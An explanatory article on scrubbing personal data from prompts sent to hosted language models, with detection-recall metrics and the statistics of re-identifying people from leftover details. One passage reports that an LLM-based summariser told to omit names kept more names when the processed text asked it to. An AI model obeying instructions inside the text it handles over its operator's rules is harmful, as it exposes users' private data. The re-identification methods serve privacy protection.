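# PII scrubbing of prompts sent to hosted language models, and re-identification from the details that remain

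## How prompts are scrubbed before they reach a hosted model

PII (personally identifiable information) scrubbing finds personal identifiers in a text, such as names, phone numbers and home addresses, and masks or replaces them before anyone else receives the text. Since people began using large language models (LLMs) for everyday work, they have also used scrubbers on prompts sent to hosted LLMs, which run on a company's servers, outside the user's control. Companies put scrubbers in front of support and hiring systems, and individuals can install them in a browser. Developers usually judge a scrubber by its detection recall, the share of identifiers in a text that it finds, and good scrubbers now find well over 90%. Even so, scrubbing may not protect the person who wrote the prompt, because the remaining text can still include details such as their age, job or recent divorce.

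### Who can see a prompt

In an ordinary business system, one copy of a prompt goes to the model provider, another to the application's logs, and often a third to an observability platform, where engineers keep prompts and responses for debugging (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Redacting Personal Data*). According to the policy text quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, may in turn disclose personal data to hosting companies, customer service vendors, web analytics services, search and shopping providers and, under a newer wording, marketing partners. If the user has switched on a plugin, a third-party service that the model can call to book a trip or search a shop, the service's operator also receives prompt data.

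Lawsuits can also expose prompts to readers the user did not expect. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for ChatGPT logs as evidence. OpenAI held tens of billions of them. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the plaintiffs asked the court in July 2025 for a sample of 120 million conversations and later accepted 20 million. OpenAI offered to hand over only those that a keyword search would find. A magistrate judge ordered production of the whole sample in November 2025, and the district court upheld the order in January 2026. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) had objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the claims, and that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters or ask about their immigration status. The plaintiffs' outside lawyers and their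 hired technical consultants may read the sample, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In March 2026 the same magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Users could not count on a provider's deletion schedule either. For part of 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep consumer conversations indefinitely, and that requirement ended on 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

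Scrubbing a prompt on the user's machine keeps the removed names from later reaching logs, contractors or court exhibits. Yashwant and colleagues therefore advise companies to redact prompts before calling the model, not only before writing the logs.

### Detect, replace, send, restore

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) teaches its researchers the standard pattern, which is to detect the identifiers in the text, replace each one, send the cleaned text, and restore the real values in the answer if it needs them.

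Scrubbers use rules to detect anything with a fixed shape, such as an email address, a phone number or a social security number. Names have no fixed shape, so scrubbers add named-entity recognition (NER), software that marks the names of people, places, organisations and similar items. Yashwant and colleagues tested rules with and without NER on 100 synthetic résumés. Rules alone found every phone number and address, and also every mention of the applicant, whose name the system already knew, but they missed all 100 names of the applicants' references. Three designs that added NER caught everything, although the résumés were short and uniform, and Yashwant and colleagues expect some misses on messier text. The fastest of the three added little delay, taking about 13 milliseconds on top of a model call with a median of nine seconds.

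Some newer scrubbers use a small language model to detect PII. One is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and labels text in eight categories: private persons, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for a person's age, occupation or family circumstances. The official US definition of PII, as quoted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much wider. It covers information that can trace someone's identity "either alone or when combined with other information", and an age or a job can do that in combination. So a scrubber can remove all the PII on its own list and still leave a good deal of PII by the government's definition. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and describes Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization tool".

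Scrubbers replace identifiers in different ways. A plain mask such as REDACTED hides the value, but it also prevents the model from telling two masked people apart. Numbered placeholders solve this by keeping the same label, such as PERSON_1, for a person throughout the text. The scheme of Yashwant and colleagues, however, replaces "Andre Kowalczyk" with PERSON_1 and a later "Andre" with PERSON_2, giving one man two labels. Other systems substitute an invented value of the same type, so the text still reads naturally. *SurrogateShield* (2026) gives the example of a user called Sarah Chen, with a social security number and a street address in Tempe, Arizona. The model receives a message from Ashley Wise, with a different number and an address in Springfield, Washington. It would presumably give the wrong answer to a question that depended on Arizona law.

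Different kinds of personal data need different methods of substitution. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a system that encrypts phone and card numbers digit by digit, so that the result still looks like a phone or card number. This method doesn't work for dates, because only 73,049 of the 100 million possible eight-digit strings are real days between 1900 and 2099, and an encrypted birthday would almost never be a plausible date. The system therefore numbers the valid dates from 0 to 73,048, encrypts a date's position in that list, repeats the encryption if the result falls outside the range, and substitutes the date at the new position. Where the order of events matters, it can instead shift every date in a document by the same secret number of days. For names, it uses a secret key to choose a substitute from a large pool and records the pair in a table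 on the user's device. The key changes with each session, so the provider cannot link two conversations just by noticing the same false name in both.

To restore the original details, the software searches the model's answer for the placeholders or stand-ins and replaces them with the originals from the local table, which LBNL tells its staff never to transmit. Restoration can fail if the model doesn't copy a placeholder faithfully. In *PromptGraph* (2026), the local software restores a placeholder only if its identifier matches an entry in the private table and passes a further consistency check. Placeholders that the model has changed or made up stay unresolved in the answer. This inconveniences the user but keeps a malformed token from retrieving the wrong person's details.

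LBNL tells researchers that they may send sanitised text to any model without worrying about where it ends up. This is right for the values that the scrubber removed. Elmahallawy and colleagues are more careful about the limits of their system, stating that its guarantees cover only the PII that the detector finds and that it does not prevent inference from context.

### Casper, a worked example from 2024

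*Casper* (Chong, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early scrubbers built for ordinary users, a Chrome extension that cleans prompts typed into ChatGPT. Its components are now dated, but each of the steps above is easy to follow in it, and scrubbers are still advertised with the kind of scores it reported.

The design starts from a threat model, a statement of whom the system defends against. Chong and colleagues assume an honest user with an uncompromised computer. They trust the provider to answer the request and apply normal security, but not to withstand an attack. The provider may also reuse prompts for research or product improvement, and data could then escape through a breach or through model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model to recover what it learned in training. They treat plugin operators the same way but rate them as riskier because their practices vary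 more. The danger in this threat model is a leak of identifiers. *Veil-Then-Reveal*, two years later, assumes a provider that answers correctly but may also log and analyse prompts, connect them across sessions, and draw on auxiliary information, which is anything an attacker knows from elsewhere, such as a public register or an account history.

Casper works in three layers, all on the user's machine. When the user presses Control-Enter, a rule filter checks the prompt against ten patterns for things like phone numbers and passwords, and against any keywords the user has added, such as their own name. An NER model then marks people, places, organisations and miscellaneous names, and Casper acts on those marked with a confidence of at least 90 out of 100. For each item these two layers catch, Casper invents a substitute and stores the pair in the browser. When the user later presses Control-Shift,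 Casper shows the answer with the real values restored.

The third layer is meant to catch prompts that are private even though they contain no identifiers, such as "I feel dizzy and nauseous in the morning at the 10th week." A small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, receives the prompt's nouns and answers yes or no to whether they contain medical information, then does the same for legal information. It checks one topic at a time because accuracy fell from 96.6% to 32.4% when it checked several at once. The layer opens a warning box but removes nothing, so once the user acknowledges the warning, the sensitive sentence can go to the provider as written.

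Chong and colleagues tested Casper on 4,000 prompts written by GPT-4 Turbo. They report 98.5% accuracy on PII and 89.9% on sensitive topics. The 98.5% is the share of 1,000 prompts containing a named entity that Casper flagged. It also wrongly flagged 13.3% of another 1,000 prompts without personal information, often because of harmless place names, as in "What is the capital of France?" Across both sets, it classified about 92.6% of prompts correctly. The 89.9% is the average of its detection rates on 500 medical prompts (96.6%) and 500 legal prompts (83.2%), and it excludes false alarms on the 1,000 control prompts.

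The test measured whether Casper noticed a name or a topic, so neither number shows whether a reader of the cleaned prompt could work out who sent it. The test could hardly have measured that, because a machine wrote the prompts and most were general questions, such as one about networking tips for professionals at a made-up company. The omission is a little surprising, because the same paper mentions the best-known warning about re-identification, the 2006 case in which the internet company AOL released 20 million search queries for research and people identified individual users from them.

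### A prompt with every name removed

Suppose a user types the following. The person, the practice and the county are all invented.

> I'm Dana Whitlow, a 47-year-old woman who owns a large-animal veterinary practice in Marlow County. My divorce came through last spring, I've started treatment for alcohol dependence, and the state board has written to me. Help me answer.

The prompt contains two named entities, a person and a place. A scrubber with numbered placeholders finds both and sends this:

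> I'm PERSON_1, a 47-year-old woman who owns a large-animal veterinary practice in LOCATION_1. My divorce came through last spring, I've started treatment for alcohol dependence, and the state board has written to me. Help me answer.

This catches both named entities. Casper would probably also have warned Dana that she was about to share medical and legal information, but she would have sent the prompt anyway because she needs help with that information.

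A direct identifier is a detail that identifies one person by itself. The only one in the prompt was the name. A quasi-identifier is a detail that many people share but that can identify one of them when combined with other details. The county is a quasi-identifier, and it was removed only because NER happens to detect place names.

| Detail in the prompt | What kind of detail it is | After scrubbing |
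|---|---|---|
| Dana Whitlow | Direct identifier | Masked |
| Marlow County | Quasi-identifier | Masked |
| 47 years old, a woman | Quasi-identifiers | Still there |
| Owner of a large-animal veterinary practice | Quasi-identifier | Still there |
| Divorced last spring | Quasi-identifier, and private to many people | Still there |
| Letter from the state board | Private, and a quasi-identifier to anyone who knows of it | Still there |
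| Treatment for alcohol dependence | Private, and known to few | Still there |

Dana's anonymity set is everyone who fits the details left in the text. If it held ten thousand women, the masked prompt would reveal little about any of them. Each further detail can shrink the set, and so can linkage, the matching of details in a scrubbed text with auxiliary information about a known person. Someone might compare the prompt with a register of licensed vets, then with the websites of their practices. In an example from NIST, a file of hospital tests has no names or patient numbers, but someone can identify the patients by joining it to a second file that lists rooms, times and names. Linkage that leads to the right named person is re-identification.

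Statisticians who publish data about people have long distinguished two risks that Dana now faces. Identity disclosure means that the recipient learns who wrote the text. Attribute disclosure means that the recipient learns a fact about a person, whether or not the text revealed the name. The two often happen together, as when a colleague reads the masked prompt, recognises Dana and so discovers the alcohol treatment. But attribute disclosure can also happen alone. Suppose a log contains two prompts that both fit Dana, and each mentions treatment for alcohol dependence. A reader who knows that one of them is hers learns about the treatment without knowing which prompt she wrote. NIST also lists inferential disclosure, where the released data let someone estimate a fact about a person more accurately than before, and treats identity and attribute disclosure as the high-confidence cases of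 inferential disclosure.

Whether scrubbing protects Dana therefore depends on what it is meant to protect. To protect her identity, a scrubber has to leave an anonymity set that stays large even after a determined reader uses everything they know or can look up. Masking her name helps, but how much depends on the rest of the text. To protect the fact of her treatment, the scrubber would have to hide that fact from the recipient, or at least keep anyone from linking it to her. Masking names does not hide the fact, and the model has to read about her drinking to help with a letter about it.

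The same gap appeared in the litigation over the 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI ran them through a de-identification tool, and the court counted that step among the safeguards for users, along with the smaller sample and a protective order restricting use of the material. But OpenAI complained in a filing that the court had overlooked a sworn declaration explaining the tool's purpose. As quoted in the Ars Technica report *OpenAI slams court order*, the process does not aim to remove information that is "non-identifying but may nonetheless be private", such as a journalist's use of ChatGPT to prepare an article. Under that rule, the tool would remove Dana's name but leave her treatment for alcohol dependence in the file.

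## What detection recall measures

A scrubber that masks Dana Whitlow's name and county has found every identifier on its list, so its detection recall on that prompt is 100%. To produce a figure like this, testers need texts in which someone has already marked all the identifiers. They run the detector on those texts and compare. A marked identifier that the detector finds is a true positive (TP), one that it misses is a false negative (FN), and a harmless item that it flags is a false positive (FP). Then:

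detection recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Detection recall drops when the detector misses identifiers, and precision drops when it masks text it should have left alone. Many papers combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum and is high only if both are high.

Detection recall means little without a limit on false alarms, since a program that masked every word would score 100%. Many detectors also have an adjustable threshold, so the same software can give several scores. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) set each detector's threshold to meet the same false-alarm limit on 100,000 real chatbot conversations before comparing detection recall. Even the sample email in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter contains a false alarm. The model masks a product's launch date, although its date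 category covers only dates that identify a private person.

### What counts as one catch

Suppose Dana Whitlow writes again and gives her full name, phone number and address, 4821 Old Quarry Road, Apartment 6, Marlow. That makes three identifiers and ten words, counting the phone number as one word. The detector masks everything except "Whitlow".

The same output can get different scores depending on what the tester counts. Some testers count tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. If each word here is one token, the detector caught nine of ten and scores 90%. Others count whole identifiers. If they accept only complete matches, the detector found two of three and scores 67%. If they accept any overlap, the half-masked name counts as found and the score is 100%. A tester who checks whether the whole document is clean would count it as a failure, because Dana's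 surname is still readable.

Published scores depend heavily on how matches are counted. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. One of them, Privacy Filter, had an F1 of 0.512 when any overlap counted as a match and 0.171 when the boundaries had to match exactly. Testers also disagree about whether a detector must identify the right type of PII or only mask it. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) scores one scrubber both ways. Accepting any masking makes more sense for privacy, because a phone number masked as a date is still hidden.

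Pooled scores also give common types more weight than rare ones. A detector that finds all of 90 email addresses and none of 10 names has a pooled recall of 90%, but only 50% if each type counts equally. Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source scrubber that combines rules with NER, got a pooled F1 of 0.195 on the REDACT records and an F1 of 0.063 when averaged over the benchmark's 51 types.

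"Per document" can also mean either the share of documents containing an identifier in which the tool detected one, or the share of those documents with no identifiers left after scrubbing. Only the second measures how often a prompt goes out clean, and it can be far below the headline figure. In the résumé test by Yashwant and colleagues, rules alone caught 88.9% of the 900 identifiers, but a name remained in every one of the 100 résumés.

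### How small miss rates add up

If a detector catches each identifier with probability r, independently of the others, then it catches all n identifiers in a text with probability r^n.

| Detection recall | 3 identifiers | 10 identifiers | 30 identifiers | 50 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 98% | 94% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
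| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

A detector with 99% recall will miss at least one identifier in about a quarter of texts that contain 30. Few prompts contain that many, but an account history easily does. If someone sends 100 prompts with three identifiers in each, there is about a 5% chance that the detector will catch all 300.

Real misses are not independent, so the formula is only approximate and can err in either direction. Each résumé contained nine identifiers, and at 88.9% recall the formula predicts that about 35% of the résumés would be fully scrubbed. None were, because each had exactly one name that the rules could not find. When misses are concentrated in a few documents, more documents are fully scrubbed than the formula predicts, but the people in the remaining documents have several identifiers exposed.

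Tutoring chats show this second pattern. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) introduces MathEd-PII, a benchmark built from 1,000 sessions on a US tutoring platform. The best-scoring detector tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, found about 82% of the identifiers in ordinary conversation and 62% in stretches full of mathematics.

### Names that detectors miss

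The platform scrubbed its transcripts with Presidio and some rules of its own before sharing them. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to look for personal information the scrubber had missed, and checked and corrected the model's work on a sample. They found 201 messages that still contained personal information, 159 of them with names. In similar examples they made up to illustrate the pattern, Presidio catches "hey Olivia" but misses "hey olivia". If a student never types capitals, the scrubber could miss the same friend's name in session after session.

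The spelling of a name can affect detection as much as its capitalisation. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. Adomite, for example, is a surname, and adamite is a mineral. They put each name into five two-sentence texts that would make sense for either a person or a thing, such as one about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. They then had 12 language models, a conventional NER model and a commercial tool look for personal information in the texts.

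On 200 common American first names, all but one of the 14 detectors scored 96% or more. On the ambiguous names they scored between 59% and 87%. GPT-5 scored 97% on the common names, 72% on the ambiguous ones and 12% on names that resemble minerals. The texts were designed to be hard. Human volunteers, who saw names that the models often got wrong, recognised only about two-thirds of them as people. Pham and colleagues later added two newer models, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which did better and found 92–93% of the ambiguous names. They still missed about one in thirteen, and the misses fall on people with unusual names, so the average over all names is a poor measure of the risk to someone called Adomite.

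Prompts consist largely of instructions, and a language model used as the detector may also follow them. Pham and colleagues tested this on Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its Claude models, which tells the summarising model to leave out names. When a simulated user asked a chatbot to paraphrase a text containing an ambiguous name, the name appeared in 3.9% of the summaries. When the user also asked the chatbot to keep the name exactly as written, it appeared in 18.2%. This ordinary request concerned the paraphrase, but the summariser followed it too. A scrubber that relies on a language model could make the same mistake with any prompt that says "keep the names as they are".

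### Scores from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's Privacy Filter has one of the best headline scores. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) reports a detection recall of 98% per token on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic multilingual benchmark. Recall is 79.5% on SPY, a synthetic set of medical and legal questions, unless the model first gets extra training on such text. In short test sentences that OpenAI had language models write, Privacy Filter found 86% of the identifiers that came just after a phrase like "my home landline number", 58% of those that stood alone, and only 21% of addresses that stood alone. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 63% recall on the 100 sample texts that come with the model, where Privacy Filter most often missed non-English addresses.

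OpenAI says Privacy Filter is not a compliance certification or a substitute for policy review in high-stakes settings. The company expects the model to miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming conventions.

Presidio's results range even more widely. With some added rules, it caught all the PII in the short, uniform résumés, but *PIIBench* (2026), which merges ten datasets, puts Presidio's detection recall at 13%. Part of the gap arises because a detector scores zero on any type of PII it has no rule or label for.

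Commercial cloud tools had trouble detecting US social security numbers, even though these have a fixed format. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. They compared Presidio with tools from Google, Amazon and Microsoft's Azure on 1,773 human-annotated documents. Azure's tool missed about 30% of the documents that contained a social security number. They rejected automatic detection for the audit and relied on people to read the pages.

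| Detector | Test text | Unit | Detection recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio with added rules | Synthetic résumés | Identifier | 100% | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Presidio | Tutoring chats | Identifier | 75% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Presidio | Most sensitive types, 25 languages | Identifier | 7% | Vats and colleagues |
| Presidio | Social security numbers in scans | Document | 97% | Larson and Leach |
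| Google DLP | Social security numbers in scans | Document | 93% | Larson and Leach |
| Amazon Comprehend | Social security numbers in scans | Document | 77% | Larson and Leach |
| Azure | Social security numbers in scans | Document | 70% | Larson and Leach |
| Privacy Filter | PII-Masking-300k | Token | 98% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | SPY | Token | 80% | OpenAI |
| Privacy Filter | Most sensitive types, 25 languages | Identifier | 57% | Vats and colleagues |
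| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Most sensitive types, 25 languages | Identifier | 77% | Vats and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Tutoring chats | Identifier | 76% | Zhou and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Ambiguous names | Name | 72% | Pham and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash | Ambiguous names | Name | 92–93% | Pham and colleagues |

On the tutoring chats, Gemini 3 Pro found hardly more personal data than Presidio, but its precision was 89% against Presidio's 25%. Presidio repeatedly mistook arithmetic for personal data and flagged 3,386 false dates in a collection with only three real ones. The platform's own scrubber had the same problem. Of the 4,648 messages in which it had masked something, 65% contained masking that Zhou and colleagues judged wrong. In one, a student had apparently divided 9351 by 7, and the scrubber had replaced the digits after the decimal point with a marker for a driver's licence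 number. A tutoring company that switched off number detection to avoid masking mathematics would raise its precision but leave real phone numbers exposed.

### What the count leaves out

Detection recall counts only the items annotators marked, and annotators disagree. Hsu and Berlin wrote their own definitions for 12 kinds of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel a public benchmark from AI4Privacy, which also makes PII-Masking-300k. In five categories, including passport and social security numbers, between 59% and 86% of the items had the label only in the original version. One was the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the original labels call a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Ignoring the code lowers a detector's detection recall only under the original labels. Two other language models, shown a sample of the disputed items, agreed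 with the new labels only about 70% of the time.

The list of types matters even more than the labels. Larson and Leach recorded eleven kinds of sensitive detail, among them place of birth, marital status, citizenship and religion. Seven of the eleven could not be detected by any of the four tools. The only types all four covered were social security numbers and age, which together make up about 7% of the sensitive details Larson and Leach counted in the collection. A tool could therefore score 100% on the types it supports and still miss most of the sensitive details.

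Detection recall also gives every identifier the same weight. In Dana's prompt, a scrubber would score 50% whether it missed only the county or only her name. Vats and colleagues try to correct for this by sorting identifiers into three levels of sensitivity. The lowest level includes details such as city and job title, and the highest includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found 23% of the lowest level and 7% of the highest, a difference that would not show in a single pooled score. The language models did best on the most sensitive level.

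Details that were never on the list do not affect the score. Dana's age, her practice, her divorce and her treatment could all stay in the prompt without lowering it. Some tests reward a scrubber for leaving such details in. Yashwant and colleagues counted city, state, employer and skills as business terms that the scrubber had to keep, and their best designs kept all 600 of them. In their worked example, the scrubbed résumé still describes a warehouse associate in Memphis who has driven forklifts for a named logistics company since 2021. They reason that a city and state alone do not identify anyone, but they also say, about the names that rules missed, that a name with a job title and an employer is often enough to find a person.

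*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah et al., 2025) takes a different approach to measuring what remains, using an attacker who already knows a few things about someone and wants to find that person's record in a scrubbed dataset. In the paper's example, the attacker knows that a woman goes to a book club, lost her job as a physical therapist three months ago and sleeps in. A scrubbed medical record that fits those facts also mentions that she has started using marijuana. Learning this about her is attribute disclosure, and removing her name does not prevent it.

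To run the attack at scale, Xin and colleagues used a language model to split every record into single factual claims. The attacker received paraphrases of three randomly chosen claims from the original record. A search program found the closest match to each claim among the scrubbed records and picked the record that matched most often. The same language model then compared each claim in the original with the chosen record and rated it on a three-point scale from identical to unsupported. The researchers rescaled and averaged the ratings into a privacy score from 0 (all the original information remains) to 1 (none remains).

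Azure's commercial PII remover scored 0.26 on MedQA, a dataset of patient descriptions, which Xin and colleagues express as 74% of the information still being available. That information includes all the claims in a record, such as symptoms, test results and habits, so the figure does not mean that Azure missed 74% of the identifiers. Because the scale allows partial matches, 74% is an average degree of overlap and not strictly a share of facts. Unscrubbed records scored 0.15, or 85% available, so removing PII reduced what an attacker could learn by about 11 percentage points. The attacker found the right record 92% of the time before scrubbing and 79% of the time after.

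There are two reasons to read the 74% with care. MedQA consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam, so no real patients were at risk. The attacker's three facts were also always accurate because they came straight from the record, whereas a real attacker would have to work with rumours and old social media posts. But Xin and colleagues repeated the test on summaries of real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. Azure's tool scored 0.26 there too, and the attacker found the right conversation 82% of the time.

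Scrubbing with Azure barely affected how useful the medical records were. A language model answered 67% of the exam questions correctly with the scrubbed descriptions, compared with 69% with the originals and 44% with no description. Azure's tool left in place most of the facts that help answer a question about a patient. When GPT-4o instead rewrote the records over three rounds to hide eight specified attributes, including age, occupation and location, the privacy score rose to 0.53 and accuracy fell to 62%.

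Xin and colleagues do not say that every surviving fact is a privacy violation, but their score weights every claim equally, a weakness it shares with detection recall. In Dana's prompt, it would count her ownership of a veterinary practice, which is on her website, as heavily as her treatment for alcohol dependence.

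## How ordinary details single out one person

Very few people own a large-animal veterinary practice, so that public fact does far more to identify Dana than the treatment she would like to keep private. Researchers have for decades counted how many people share such details and combinations of them, mostly using US census data.

### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

In the 1990s many US states gave or sold files of hospital visits to researchers and companies. The files had no names, but they often listed each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three details next to each voter's name and address. She matched the two kinds of file and picked out the medical records of the state's governor, William Weld.

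Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated how many other people were exposed in the same way. She compared the number of residents in each ZIP code and age band with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 45 to 54, Dana's age band, 365 birthdays, ten birth years and two sexes give 7,300 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 7,300 residents in that band, Sweeney counted all of them as likely to be unique; otherwise she counted none. Across all ZIP codes and age bands, she counted 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%, as likely to be unique.

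Six years later, Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got a lower figure: 63% from the 2000 census, and 61% from the 1990 data that Sweeney had used. Golle could not explain the gap without more detail on Sweeney's method, and suggested that the 1990 tables may have given ages by ZIP code too coarsely. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains some of it too. Suppose 365 women of the same age live in one ZIP code. There are enough birthdays for each to have her own, so the rule counts all 365 as unique. In reality some birthdays will fall on two or three of the women and others on none. Golle allowed for this. If n people share a sex, a birth year and a place, the expected number with a birthday to themselves is

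n × (364/365)^(n−1)

Among 365 women, about 134, or 37%, would be unique. The rule errs in the other direction for larger groups. For example, it counts none of 730 women as unique, but about 99 would be. The two errors partly cancel out, which may be why the two studies' results are closer at county level.

| Details known, besides sex | Unique, Sweeney (1990 census) | Unique, Golle (2000 census) |
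|---|---|---|
| ZIP code and full birth date | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| ZIP code and year of birth | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| County and full birth date | 18.1% | 14.8% |
| County and year of birth | 0.00004% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the identifying power comes from the exact birthday. Dana gave her age instead, which narrows the search much less. By Golle's count, the typical American under 50 shares a sex, birth year and ZIP code with about 200 people, and a sex, birth year and county with about 3,000. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a prompt like hers. Her job and her divorce set her apart, and neither study counted those details.

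### The chance that a match is right

Uniqueness is a stricter test than an attacker needs. If two women fit a description, neither is unique, but a guess between them is right half the time. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give a formula for each quantity. Let n be the size of the population and p the probability that a person picked at random has all the details in the record. The person who wrote the record has them by definition, and is unique if none of the other n−1 people do:

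ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

Golle's birthday calculation uses the same expression, with p equal to 1/365.

Now suppose that k other people also fit. An attacker who picks one of the k+1 candidates at random is right with probability 1/(k+1). Averaging this over every possible k, weighted by how likely each is, gives what Rocher and colleagues call correctness:

κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

A population of two is enough to check the formula. The other person fits with probability p, and if so, the attacker has to guess between the two. So κ, the chance of picking the right person, should be (1 − p) + p/2, or 1 − p/2. The formula gives (2p − p²)/(2p), which is the same. For larger populations, the number of other people who fit follows a binomial distribution, and averaging the attacker's chance of success over that distribution gives the chance that at least one of n people fits, divided by np.

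The product np is roughly the expected number of other people who fit the same details. κ is close to 1 when np is far below 1 and close to 1/(np) when np is large, so with 50 expected lookalikes a guess is right about 2% of the time.

Rocher and colleagues applied these formulas to Weld's case. They estimated a 58% chance that he was the only man in his ZIP code born on 31 July 1945, and a 77% chance that Sweeney's match was correct. The two estimates are consistent, because a ξ of 0.58 implies about 0.545 expected lookalikes, and 0.42 divided by 0.545 is 0.77. If the hospital file had also listed that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have risen to 99.8%.

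Estimating p is the difficult part, because nobody has a table showing how many people share every combination of 15 attributes. Rocher and colleagues used a statistical model called a Gaussian copula, which estimates the frequency of whole combinations from how common each value is in a sample of records and how strongly each pair of attributes is related. They trained it on 1% of a census dataset. When the model put a person's chance of being unique above 95%, it was wrong about 5% of the time. They also estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique, a figure that the paper's abstract applies to all Americans.

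The work answered a common defence of releasing partial data. In its example, an insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers without names. An employer finds one record that fits a worker with breast cancer, and the insurer replies that it could belong to any of the other 99,000. The employer can calculate how likely that is, because κ, the probability that a match is correct, is estimated for the whole population rather than just the published file. It is often unlikely.

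### Dana's anonymity set

The same formula works for the scrubbed prompt. The rates below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. We start with 340 million people in the United States and assume that 1 in 100,000 owns a large-animal veterinary practice, that 40% of those owners are women, that 1 in 40 of the women is 47, and that 1 in 100 of those 47-year-olds divorced last spring.

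| Details the reader uses | Expected number of other people who fit | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a large-animal practice | 3,400 | 0.0003 |
| … and is a woman | 1,360 | 0.0007 |
| … and is 47 | 34 | 0.03 |
| … and divorced last spring | 0.34 | 0.85 |

With an expected 0.34 other matches, there is a 71% chance that no other woman in the country fits. If others do, the attacker has to guess, and κ, which accounts for this, is 0.85. Scrubbing caught both named entities in the prompt, but someone who could look up these four details for everyone would still pick Dana about 17 times in 20.

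Masking the county did help her. If the 34 other women were spread evenly across the 3,141 counties in the census tables that Sweeney used, there would be about 0.01 of them per county. A scrubber that left "Marlow County" in the text would therefore have raised κ above 0.99, even without the divorce.

Some scrubbers also look for sensitive topics, as Casper did with medical and legal ones. If a tool deleted the divorce as a family matter, 34 women would remain and κ would drop to 0.03. If it deleted only the treatment for alcohol dependence, κ would stay at 0.85, because the treatment was never part of the calculation. Keeping her drinking from the provider would be a real gain for her privacy, but the provider could still work out who she is. Deleting a sensitive topic hides the author only if the topic was also one of the details that set her apart. Deleting her age, which few people consider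 sensitive, would leave about 14 expected lookalikes and a κ of 0.07, nearly as good as deleting the divorce.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one applies to the group left by the previous step. People tend to use rates for the general population and treat the details as independent, which can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose Dana had added that she spends her days driving between farms. If 1 in 1,000 Americans does that, multiplying by that rate would shrink her estimated anonymity set a thousandfold. The actual set would hardly change, because nearly every large-animal vet drives between farms. Assuming an even spread of vets across counties is a similar mistake, because ranching counties have many large-animal vets and city counties may have none.

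Details that rarely go together cause the opposite mistake. Sweeney describes a ZIP code in Chicago that was mainly a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Neither the ZIP code nor an age of 40 is rare, but a 40-year-old living there would be easy to pick out. The divorce rate matters most in Dana's case, because it is the last step. If 1 in 25 women like her had divorced last spring, κ would be 0.55, and if only 1 in 300 had, it would be 0.95.

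### A test on scrubbed conversations

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) used κ in *RAT-Bench* to measure how well scrubbers protect people. They built 100 profiles from real combinations of details in a public sample of US census survey records, which cover nine quasi-identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each profile they chose five of the nine at random, and kept only people whose five details gave a κ above 0.9. They then added one invented direct identifier to match each profile, such as a name, phone number or social security number.

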